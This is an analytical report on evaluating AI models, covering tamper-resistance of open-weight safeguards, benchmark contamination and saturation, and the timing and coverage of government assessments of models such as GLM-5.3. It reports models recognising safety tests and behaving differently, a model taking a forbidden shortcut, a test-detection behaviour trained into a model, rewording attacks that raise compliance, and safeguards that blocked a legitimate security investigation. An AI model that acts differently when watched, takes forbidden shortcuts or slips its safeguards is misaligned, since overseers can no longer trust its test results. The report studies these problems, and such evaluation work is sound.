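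Developers of defences often report that their models resist thousands of training steps or examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only a few hundred steps when other researchers attack the same kinds of models. One likely reason is that developers train a defence against a narrow class of attacks, while outside testers can use others. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that rely on refusal, so their results are not evidence against data filtering.

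### What evaluators still cannot measure

Even the best current tests cover only part of what people do to open models. Most research on tamper resistance is about fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that researchers had not yet tested tamper-resistant models against deliberate attacks that use merging, pruning (deleting some of a model's weights), quantisation or distillation. Each of these can weaken safeguards on its own, and an attacker could combine them. Evaluators also don't know which attacks they can safely leave out, so they must choose between a resource-intensive search and a smaller one that may miss the worst case.

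Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how well a model's safeguards resist modification. They report training steps, tokens, computing power or hours of effort, and a defence can look strong by one measure and weak by another. For example, a defence that withstands 10,000 training steps may look strong, but an attacker could run that many for $70. The total cost to a realistic attacker, including the cost of finding the data and the people, would be more useful for decisions about misuse, but no test measures it yet.

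Hidden ability is even harder to estimate, because a little extra training or more time to reason can lift a model well above its advertised scores, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. Casper and colleagues say that researchers understand such jumps poorly in open-weight models. An evaluator can report how much ability one team drew out of a model with a given budget, but cannot reliably estimate how much more the next team will draw out.

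## What happens to a benchmark once it is public?

Anyone can repeat a result on a published benchmark, which is why researchers shared tests such as MMLU and HarmBench. But developers can also read the questions, so a high score may come from memorised answers or from practice on very similar tasks. Eventually, most good models may score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

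### Contamination, tuning and saturation

Contamination means that a model's training data contained test items or their answers. It is often accidental, because developers train on text from the web, where people copy benchmark questions into code repositories, papers and forum posts. A contaminated model may reproduce the answer to a question that it could not otherwise solve.

Evaluators can look for contamination by asking a model to recite the test, or by comparing its scores on old and new questions. In 2024, American university researchers released LiveCodeBench, which records when each of its programming problems first appeared. They found that an early DeepSeek coding model did much worse on recent problems than on older ones it could have seen in training. The same year, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics test.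 Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well on them as on the originals.

Benchmark makers can also put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in every test file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included some of those files. Neither method catches copies of the test that lack the string.

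A developer can also tune a model towards a test without using any of its items. SemiAnalysis notes that developers can easily raise scores on public benchmarks by building training exercises that closely mimic the tasks. The model learns something this way, but the skill may be narrow. Searching the training data for test items won't reveal this tuning, so evaluators need a second test of the same skill, one the developer could not train the model for. A lower score on the second test could still mean only that the test is harder.

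Saturation can happen without any leak or special training. CAISI measured scores of 95.5% for GLM-5.2, 96.4% for GPT-5.5 and 97.7% for Claude Mythos Preview on PUMaC 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.4 points. On another competition set, SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 scored almost three points higher than Mythos Preview. Neither result is strong evidence of which model is better at mathematics. Evaluators can recognise saturation when the leading scores are near the maximum and differ by about the margin of error.

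### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to fix the code. The model passes if its fix satisfies automatic tests that it cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and kept 500. Three engineers checked each problem.

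Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the automatic tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Even if every problem outside the audit is sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which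 now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 was given the official solution and had 15 turns to draw out details from each model. Where a model seemed to have memorized a lot, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce the official fix or specific wording from the task description for some problems. This is convincing evidence that those problems were in their training data, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this affected their scores.

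Contamination and faulty marking make each other worse. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

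Models can also find answers during the test. A code repository stores the history of every change, which may include the official fix. Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the bug report and cuts off internet access.

OpenAI recommended the public part of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination through its questioning. By August, SemiAnalysis was calling SWE-bench Pro problematic too.

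### GLM-5.2 on a public and a private test

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it still used SWE-bench Verified, alongside its private test, PortBench. The table gives scores in per cent, with standard errors.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
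| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on the public test and by 36.3 on the private one. The gap was 30.6 points larger on the private test, with a standard error of about six, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Zhipu had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI responded that the model did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark CAISI called uncontaminated.

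Zhipu's GLM-5.2 may well have been trained on the public test, but OpenAI found contamination in its own models too. Contamination can explain the wider gap on PortBench only if it helped GLM-5.2 more than it helped GPT-5.5, and nobody has measured whether it did.

The scores for Opus 4.8 are another reason for caution. It beat GPT-5.5 by 6.1 points on the public test and lost to it by 17.3 on the private one. Both are closed models, yet this 23.4-point swing is about three quarters as large as the one between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The two tests may measure different skills, since one involves fixing a single bug in a Python project and the other involves rewriting an entire program in another language. CAISI also allowed twice as many tokens per task on PortBench, which may have helped some models more than others.

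Saturation is another possible cause. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% on both tests, so at first sight it had as much room to improve on one as on the other. But faulty problems lower the highest score that a model can reach by skill alone. Suppose no model could pass the 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified problems in which OpenAI found faults. The maximum would then be 83.6%, with GPT-5.5 only 2.6 points below it and GLM-5.2 8.3 points below. GPT-5.5's advantage, as a ratio of the two models' odds of success, would be:

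SWE-bench Verified, maximum 100%: (81.0 / 19.0) ÷ (75.3 / 24.7) ≈ 1.4

SWE-bench Verified, maximum 83.6%: (81.0 / 2.6) ÷ (75.3 / 8.3) ≈ 3.4

PortBench: (78.0 / 22.0) ÷ (41.7 / 58.3) ≈ 5.0

The lower maximum would account for much of the difference between the two tests. The assumption is too strong, because two Claude models scored above 83.6%, but a weaker version of the effect is likely. CAISI's hacking results also suggest that difficulty matters as much as secrecy, since GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by 31 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

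SWE-bench Verified therefore probably understated GPT-5.5's lead in software engineering, but the comparison is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 in particular was contaminated. Open models' longer lags on private tests are similarly ambiguous. A cleaner experiment would copy what Scale AI did with GSM8K, by collecting new Python bug reports, preparing them exactly as for SWE-bench Verified and keeping them secret.

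### Safety tests

The same problems can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures.

| Problem | Refusal test | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model looks safer if it has learned to refuse those particular requests | The model looks more dangerous if it has memorised the answers |
| Tuning towards the test | The model looks safer if the developer trained it on similar requests | The model looks safer if the developer removed only the knowledge that the test covers |
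| Saturation | Nearly every model refuses nearly everything, so rare failures are hard to compare | Nearly every model passes, so the test cannot show which is more dangerous |

A developer who trains a model to refuse HarmBench's published requests will get a better HarmBench score, but the model may still comply when someone rewords them. When Galisai and colleagues reworded AILuminate's requests, the compliance rate across 31 models rose from 3.84% to about 55%. The increase was 14 percentage points for Anthropic's models and 72.5 for Moonshot's. These figures don't prove that anyone trained on AILuminate, because ordinary safety training also uses plainly worded harmful requests. But they mean that a good score on the plainly worded requests is poor evidence of how a model will respond to reworded ones.

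Overcoming saturation in a refusal test takes many requests. To distinguish a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests from one that complies with 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 2,400 requests per model for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. CAISI's test of help with cybercrime has 30 requests.

Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge can be dangerous because grading it requires an answer key that experts have checked, and a detailed key on making a pathogen would help someone who wanted to make one. WMDP omits the most hazardous material for this reason.

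Hacking tests carry another risk because a program can score them, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. ExploitBench is public and gives credit for partial progress, so a developer could use it to train a model to exploit software vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities in the test have already been patched, which limits the direct harm, but the skill might carry over to new ones. It is unknown how much a public test would add to the training material hackers already have.

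### "Safetywashing"

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, questioned whether many safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from general ability. They combined each model's scores on standard capability tests into one number, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation across dozens of models. They then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that number. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement.

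A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress in safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing". But jailbreak resistance depended much less on general ability, and more capable models did worse on WMDP because they had more hazardous knowledge.

A safety test can still be useful despite a high correlation. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, even if it improved only because it was larger. The study is a stronger argument against crediting safety research with such gains, or assuming that safety needs no separate effort.

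Several of the same researchers released MASK in 2025 to separate honesty from knowledge. MASK first uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then pressures it to say otherwise. A model that states a false belief it actually holds counts as honest. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest, so a benchmark can avoid the problem if its designers separate the two from the start.

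### Models that recognise a test

Greater ability can also distort a safety score by helping a model detect that it is being tested. Publishing a benchmark probably makes detection easier, because the test scenarios and papers about them end up in training data.

Neo Research, a Singapore company, adapted a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation in which someone plans to shut it down or threatens its goals. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour 60% of the time, compared with 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The highest rate, nearly 80%, belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, a closed American model. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning, so a low rate is not necessarily evidence that a model is well behaved.

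In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference to the success rate. Telling them its true purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling them a false purpose lowered it. A model may, for example, treat a test of caution as a test of persistence and continue despite a warning that would stop it in real use.

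A small experiment on a newer model found a much larger effect from a single sentence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses just one task. The result may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's, because the sentence mentioned behaviour and so gave Fable 5.2 a strong hint about the test's purpose.

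Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models in it considered the possibility of a test much less often than in Petri, the Anthropic testing tool it was based on. But a model might recognise a test without saying so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, and that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Fewer mentions of a test are therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

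Developers can also build tests from records of real use. OpenAI thinks models are less likely to recognize these as tests, but notes that outside evaluators generally cannot get the data because users' conversations are private. The method also suits closed models better than open ones, because a company that publishes weights sees only the conversations on its own service, not what people do with downloaded copies.

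Open weights also let researchers try to make a model behave during a test as it would in normal use, by changing its activations. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained an open-weight Nemotron model to write code in a particular style only when it detected a test. They then found a direction in the model's activations related to test recognition and changed the activations along it. The model wrote code as it would in normal use, even when the prompt contained clear signs of a test. Hua and colleagues had trained this behaviour into the model, so the method may work less well on a model that learned to recognise tests by itself.

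### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping the items private is the most direct protection against contamination and tuning, as CAISI does with PortBench and Gray Swan does with its benchmarks. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, although it admits they take a lot of resources. Private tests are easier to protect when the model is open. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Zhipu never saw the questions. It tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, where secrecy depends on how the provider handles the data.

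Outsiders can't check a private benchmark for mistakes, which is a disadvantage. OpenAI could discover the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it had the problems, the official fixes and the automatic tests. Three engineers had approved every problem, yet at least one in six was faulty. PortBench may be much better, but a rival developer who suspects that its marking is unfair has no way to find out. Models can also saturate a private benchmark, as they do public ones.

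Renewing the questions regularly preserves more of this openness. An organiser can use new questions for a few months and then publish them, so that outsiders can eventually check all the marking. LiveCodeBench similarly uses problems that are too recent to be in a model's training data. Renewal also lets the organiser raise the difficulty when scores bunch at the top. The difficulty can also change by accident, so organisers need to keep some questions from one round to the next or retest older models. Retesting is simple for open-weight models, which stay available, but may be impossible for a closed model that its developer has withdrawn. Even with renewal, developers can tune models towards the general style of the questions, and questions that test weapons knowledge would still be hazardous to publish after they are retired.

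With a held-out server, an organiser keeps the answers, or the whole test, private and scores every model. ImageNet and GLUE used this arrangement, and MLCommons uses it for the hidden half of AILuminate. If the two halves are equally difficult, a much better score on the published half is evidence of contamination or tuning. Outsiders can inspect the published half, but they have to trust the organiser to run the hidden one fairly and to prevent repeated attempts. Chatbot Arena failed to prevent repeated attempts when it allowed private testing of many versions of one model.

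Evaluators can also publish their method without the test content. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives the number of cybercrime requests, the kinds of activity they cover, the scoring rules, the token budgets and the model settings. Similar details allowed critics of CAISI's earlier DeepSeek report to challenge its choice and weighting of tests. But readers can't tell from these details whether a particular request was dangerous, or whether a grader mistook a vague answer for a useful one. CAISI describes its biology requests only as sensitive, and it has good reason not to publish them.

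For most coding and refusal tests, the best compromise seems to be to replace the questions regularly and publish the old ones, because this only delays outside checking. Tests of weapons knowledge must stay secret permanently, so only a few approved outsiders can check them. SecureBio already shares its virology questions in this way. AISI and CAISI could mark a sample of each other's items and publish how often they disagreed, which would give the public an error rate without revealing any questions.

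## Can safety evaluation keep pace with open releases?

Replacing outdated tests takes time, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Whether evaluators are keeping up depends on how soon they test new models, what share of models they test, and whether their tests still measure current dangers. A government institute could test every leading model within a week of release and still learn little if its tests were too easy for them.

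### How soon governments test a new model

The table gives the dates for five leading open-weight models, all of them Chinese.

| Model | Announced | Weights released | First public government assessment | Days from weights to assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 (CAISI) | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 (CAISI) | 30 at most |
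| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 (CAISI) | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 (UK AISI and CAISI) | −4 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | August 25 or 28, 2026 | September 17, 2026 (CAISI) | 20–23 |

CAISI gives no release day for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it evaluated the model in April and published the results on May 1, so the delay between release and publication was at most 30 days. It was probably much shorter, because AISI counts five months from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests a release in late April.

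The cover of the GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8, but the text gives Zhipu's stock-market value as of July 17. According to a web summary by CAISI (2026), the centre completed the assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, so it must have updated the text in between. The public waited 31 days for the assessment, and the testing was already over for the last nine.

EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that, according to NIST, Zhipu released the GLM-5.3 weights two weeks after the launch, which would be August 28. The Italian IT company noze, in *GLM-5.3* (2026), dates the release to August 25, three days before Zhipu's deadline.

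A month is quick for a detailed technical report, but leading open models are soon overtaken. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking for 41 days, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, and CAISI's report was public for only the last ten of those days. The GLM-5.3 assessment was more timely, appearing 48 days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Users download open models before safety assessments are published. By noze's count, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 94,403 times by September 2. They had also downloaded 74,544 copies from Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning software, in the GGUF format for local use. CAISI published its findings on the model 15 days later.

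### Testing before the weights come out

UK AISI and CAISI could assess Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights because the company had announced the model eleven days earlier. They tested a hosted version and published their results a week after the announcement, which gave network defenders four days' notice of what the model could do.

Because the institutes began testing before Kimi's weights were public, they had to use the hosted version, on which they could run only a few tests. They based their estimate of Kimi's overall hacking ability on the 41 tasks of a single benchmark, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were released.

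Testing a hosted version also risks exposing private test questions to whoever runs the server, and evaluators can't fine-tune the model as an attacker would unless the developer lets them.

Zhipu left a similar gap before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. It planned to give selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, according to Axios. CAISI's assessment appeared 34 days after the launch, so Zhipu would have had to hold the weights back for about five weeks for the public to see the assessment first. Both companies chose to leave these gaps. Moonshot had earlier released Kimi K2 Thinking without one, and Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 without one.

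### What share of models anyone tests

By a simple count, hardly any released models get an independent safety test. Gray Swan's tracker has reports on 78 models, while Hugging Face hosts more than three million:

78 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.0026%, or about one model in 38,000

Even this overstates the coverage of open models, because Gray Swan's reports include closed models, which are not on Hugging Face. Gray Swan also has not run every test on every model on the tracker. It has run its tests of chemical and biological safeguards on 54 models and its cheating test on 20.

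But the count makes coverage look worse than it is. Most models on Hugging Face have few users, and many are small models for jobs such as search, which could not help anyone plan an attack. A more useful measure weights each model by the harm it could do:

share of risk covered = total risk from tested models ÷ total risk from all models

Suppose 40 models carry 100 units of risk each, and the other three million carry 0.0005 units each. The 40 then account for 4,000 units and the rest for 1,500. An evaluator could cover 73% of the risk by testing only those 40, or about one model in 75,000.

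Nobody knows how dangerous abilities are distributed across open models, but there is good reason to expect the distribution to be uneven. The most dangerous abilities depend on training that few companies can afford, and most other developers start from those companies' models. Evaluators can therefore learn a lot about what open models can do from a few dozen well-chosen tests.

They reveal much less about how derivatives behave, because a derivative keeps some properties of the original model and loses others.

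| Derivative | Does the original's capability result still apply? | Does the original's refusal result still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights in another file format | Yes | Yes, but only for the model without filters |
| Quantised copy | Roughly | Often, but not reliably |
| Version fine-tuned for an ordinary job | Roughly | No |
| Version with its refusals removed | Yes, if the evaluator got past the refusals | No |
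| Version with extensive further training | Only as a minimum | No |

In early September, the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* listed 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones. An evaluator studying refusals would have had to test all 40 as well as the original. For hacking ability, the evaluator could reasonably have tested only the original and the fine-tuned versions, and assumed that the quantised copies were about as capable as the original.

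Extensive further training can quickly make even a capability result out of date, as it did when Zhipu turned GLM-5.2's base model into GLM-5.3. In Zhipu's own tests on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 29 within a two-hour limit and GLM-5.3 solved 105. CAISI had published its report on GLM-5.2 28 days before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3.

Another group with enough money and skill could have trained GLM-5.2 further in private. That version would not appear in any count of public models, so evaluators can only estimate its abilities by modifying the original themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI did not do this for GLM-5.2, nor did it test any version with the refusals removed.

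Evaluators also have to decide which original models to test, and CAISI seems to choose by ability more than by popularity. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek-R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Testing the most capable models makes sense for an evaluator worried about the worst attack, but it can miss the models that most people use. By September 2, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,348 downloads, almost five times as many as GLM-5.3, yet CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all reported on the larger model. Nationality seems to matter too, since the open-weight models named in NIST's list of CAISI news are all Chinese. The list does not name Meta's Muse Spark Open.

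Some dangers get far more attention than others. All five assessments in the table of dates measured hacking ability. Only the one for GLM-5.2 covered biology safeguards, and none measured whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Whether the tests measure the current danger

Automated tests can be quick because evaluators can run many copies of a model at once. If each of ExploitGym's 869 tasks took six hours, the longer of Zhipu's two time limits, running them one after another on a single machine would take 217 days. Splitting them across a hundred machines would reduce that to just over two days.

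Evaluators can save more time by setting shorter time limits, but they may then underestimate the models. When Zhipu raised the limit from two hours to six, Kimi K3's total rose from 36 tasks to 70, while GLM-5.3's rose only from 105 to 130. A two-hour evaluation would have missed almost half of what Kimi K3 could do in six hours.

Automated tests also become less useful as models improve. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, four publicly released closed models had already completed AISI's simulated network attack. On ExploitBench, Zhipu reports 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which it announced two months later. Two more 30-point gains would be enough to reach the maximum score.

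Hacking tests measure the danger fairly directly, because a program that breaks into a real browser in the laboratory could also break into one outside it. Tests in biology are less direct, because a beginner may still ruin an experiment after reading a model's correct answers about the procedure. To find out whether a model helps beginners, researchers have to watch them use it in the laboratory.

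*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them either to use language models or to rely on the internet alone. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, which was not a significant difference.

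Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, and it would probably take longer.

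The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended. By then, anyone could download a model with roughly the scientific knowledge of the closed models from mid-2025. In CAISI's tests, one such model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 83.8% on the science test GPQA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 78.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, scored 86.9%. This is only a rough comparison, because GPQA doesn't test practical laboratory advice.

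The trial was therefore less out of date for open models than for closed ones. Hong and colleagues took about as long to run it and publish the results as open developers took to catch up with the models tested, so the findings were published just as they began to apply to open-weight models. They soon went out of date for open models too, because a reassuring result for mid-2025 models is weak evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out nine months after the paper.

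Standards for such trials are still unsettled. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much using a model improves people's performance.

### The preparation window

Closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first, so defenders get some time to prepare before it appears in open weights. AISI describes this as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can act before similar hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards.

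Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a related idea, the "adaptation buffer", in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer is the time between when an ability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. Toner argues that governments cannot restrict an ability to a few companies for long, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, and that society should use the buffer to strengthen its defences.

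The preparation window closes when a developer publishes the weights, even if only organisations with expensive servers can run them, whereas Toner's buffer lasts until many people can use the ability. For GLM-5.3, the difference between the two was small for anyone who could rent a server, because volunteers had published several quantised versions by September 2. People who need a model that fits on a home graphics card may wait much longer, up to a year by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate.

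The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview created such a window. Anthropic's selected partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

By then the two models performed similarly. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

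Defenders could not use all of this time. Those outside Anthropic's programme had no access to Mythos Preview, and finding a vulnerability protects nobody until somebody writes a fix and users install it. The fix can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and the attacks would have needed only one click from a victim.

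How much four or five months of preparation helps also depends on the danger. A browser company can write and distribute a fix for a security flaw in that time. New vaccines, better ventilation in public buildings and checks on orders for synthetic DNA usually take years, so the same window would do much less to protect people from a biological attack.

### The hopeful case

Optimists argue that closed models show early what open ones will be able to do, and that open release lets far more people test a model.

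The warning was accurate for hacking, because by the autumn open models had repeated the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Evaluators already had suitable tests, including ExploitBench, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3.

But testing closed models gives warning only of the abilities that open models may later have. Tests of Mythos Preview could not have revealed how easily people would get past GLM-5.3's refusals. There would also be no warning if an open developer reached a dangerous ability first, or if a closed developer kept its best model secret.

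The evidence that openness increases the number of evaluators is also fairly good. The results of five evaluations of GLM-5.3 were public within nine weeks of August 28, the later of its two possible release dates.

| Evaluator | Results public | Days after August 28 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | September 17 | 20 |
| Anthropic (Fasano and colleagues) | September 29 | 32 |
| Irregular (AsiaOne) | October 29, at the latest | 62 |
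| Epoch AI, Firefox attacks | October 29 | 62 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute (日本時事新聞) | October 30 | 63 |

Outsiders can test closed models, but they need the developer's permission to do so without filters, which they did not need for GLM-5.3. Zhipu also published the software, settings and time limits behind its scores, which noze points out is enough for others to repeat the tests or dispute them.

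However, all five evaluations were mainly about hacking, so the additional evaluators made the findings on hacking more reliable but added little about other dangers.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, according to Axios. Zhipu claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 that it rates as critical or high in severity.

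### The worried case

Pessimists object that a developer cannot take back a model after publishing its weights, and that open developers catch up faster than evaluators can build new tests.

Few people dispute that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Governments face the same limit. In October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting AI technologies that generate malicious code, but EconoTimes reports that the ban would not cover technologies already public through open-source releases.

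For this reason, whether an assessment comes before the weights matters more than whether it takes two weeks or five. Companies can still use one that comes 20 days afterwards to learn which attacks to prepare for, but it cannot keep the model away from attackers. Of the five models in the table of dates, only Kimi K3 had a public government assessment before its weights came out, and that assessment covered only hacking.

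Axios reports that in August, before GLM-5.3's weights came out, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Open-source agent software can run closed models as well as open ones, so the attack is not clear evidence of harm from open weights.

Only some tests are too slow to keep pace with open releases. Evaluators can start work when an ability appears in a closed model, before open models catch up. AISI estimates this lag at four to seven months for hacking. Existing automated tests take one to five weeks, including publication, which is well within the lag. Epoch AI published its Firefox experiment about nine weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which suggests that evaluators can sometimes devise a new automated test within the lag too.

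Human trials are much harder to fit in. Hong and colleagues published about eight months after their first participants started, and designing the study and recruiting people took additional time. Eight months is twice the average lag that Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 and equal to CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The worry that tests are too slow is therefore much more justified for biology than for hacking. Even if researchers began a trial on the day a dangerous closed model appeared, they would probably still be analysing the results when somebody published open weights with the same ability.

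## What should testing decide before a model's weights are released?

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, so test results can affect the decision to release them only if the testing is done first. Developers and governments disagree about which results should stop a release, and especially about what to do when the tests are inconclusive.

### The marginal-risk argument

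In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people should judge a release by the danger it adds to what already exists, which they called its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are released − expected harm if they are not

They broke the assessment into steps. Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3, in which the model built attacks from newly published Firefox security fixes, is one example.

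1. Name the threat. A criminal uses the model to turn a fix into an attack on people who have not yet updated their browsers.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Skilled programmers could already do this by hand, and some criminals could get help from a closed model if they got past its safeguards.
3. Describe the existing defences. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users are exposed only briefly.
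4. Work out what the release adds. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could build an attack for about $1,000. To estimate the marginal risk, someone would also have to find out how many criminals lacked the skill before and would now try.

Kapoor and colleagues then ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Firefox's developers, for instance, might deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Kapoor and colleagues also ask what assumptions the estimate depends on.

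Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models. They judged this risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake intimate images of real people. Their judgement on software flaws predates models that can build complete attacks, so it needs redoing.

The estimate also depends on what other developers will do. Suppose a new ability would lead to ten serious attacks a month, and a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months regardless. Releasing now adds about 30 attacks, because the later ones would have happened anyway. Most of the benefits would also have arrived three months later. Supporters of open release sometimes compare the marginal risk of one model with the total benefits of all open models, which makes the case for release look stronger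 than it is.

### Small additions that become large

Releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. Tse, Galeev and colleagues raise this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), as OpenAI's researchers did in their study of gpt-oss. Suppose a developer may publish any model that raises the risk by no more than 5% from its level the day before release. After 20 releases that each raise it by the full 5%, the risk is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times its original level, although every model passed.

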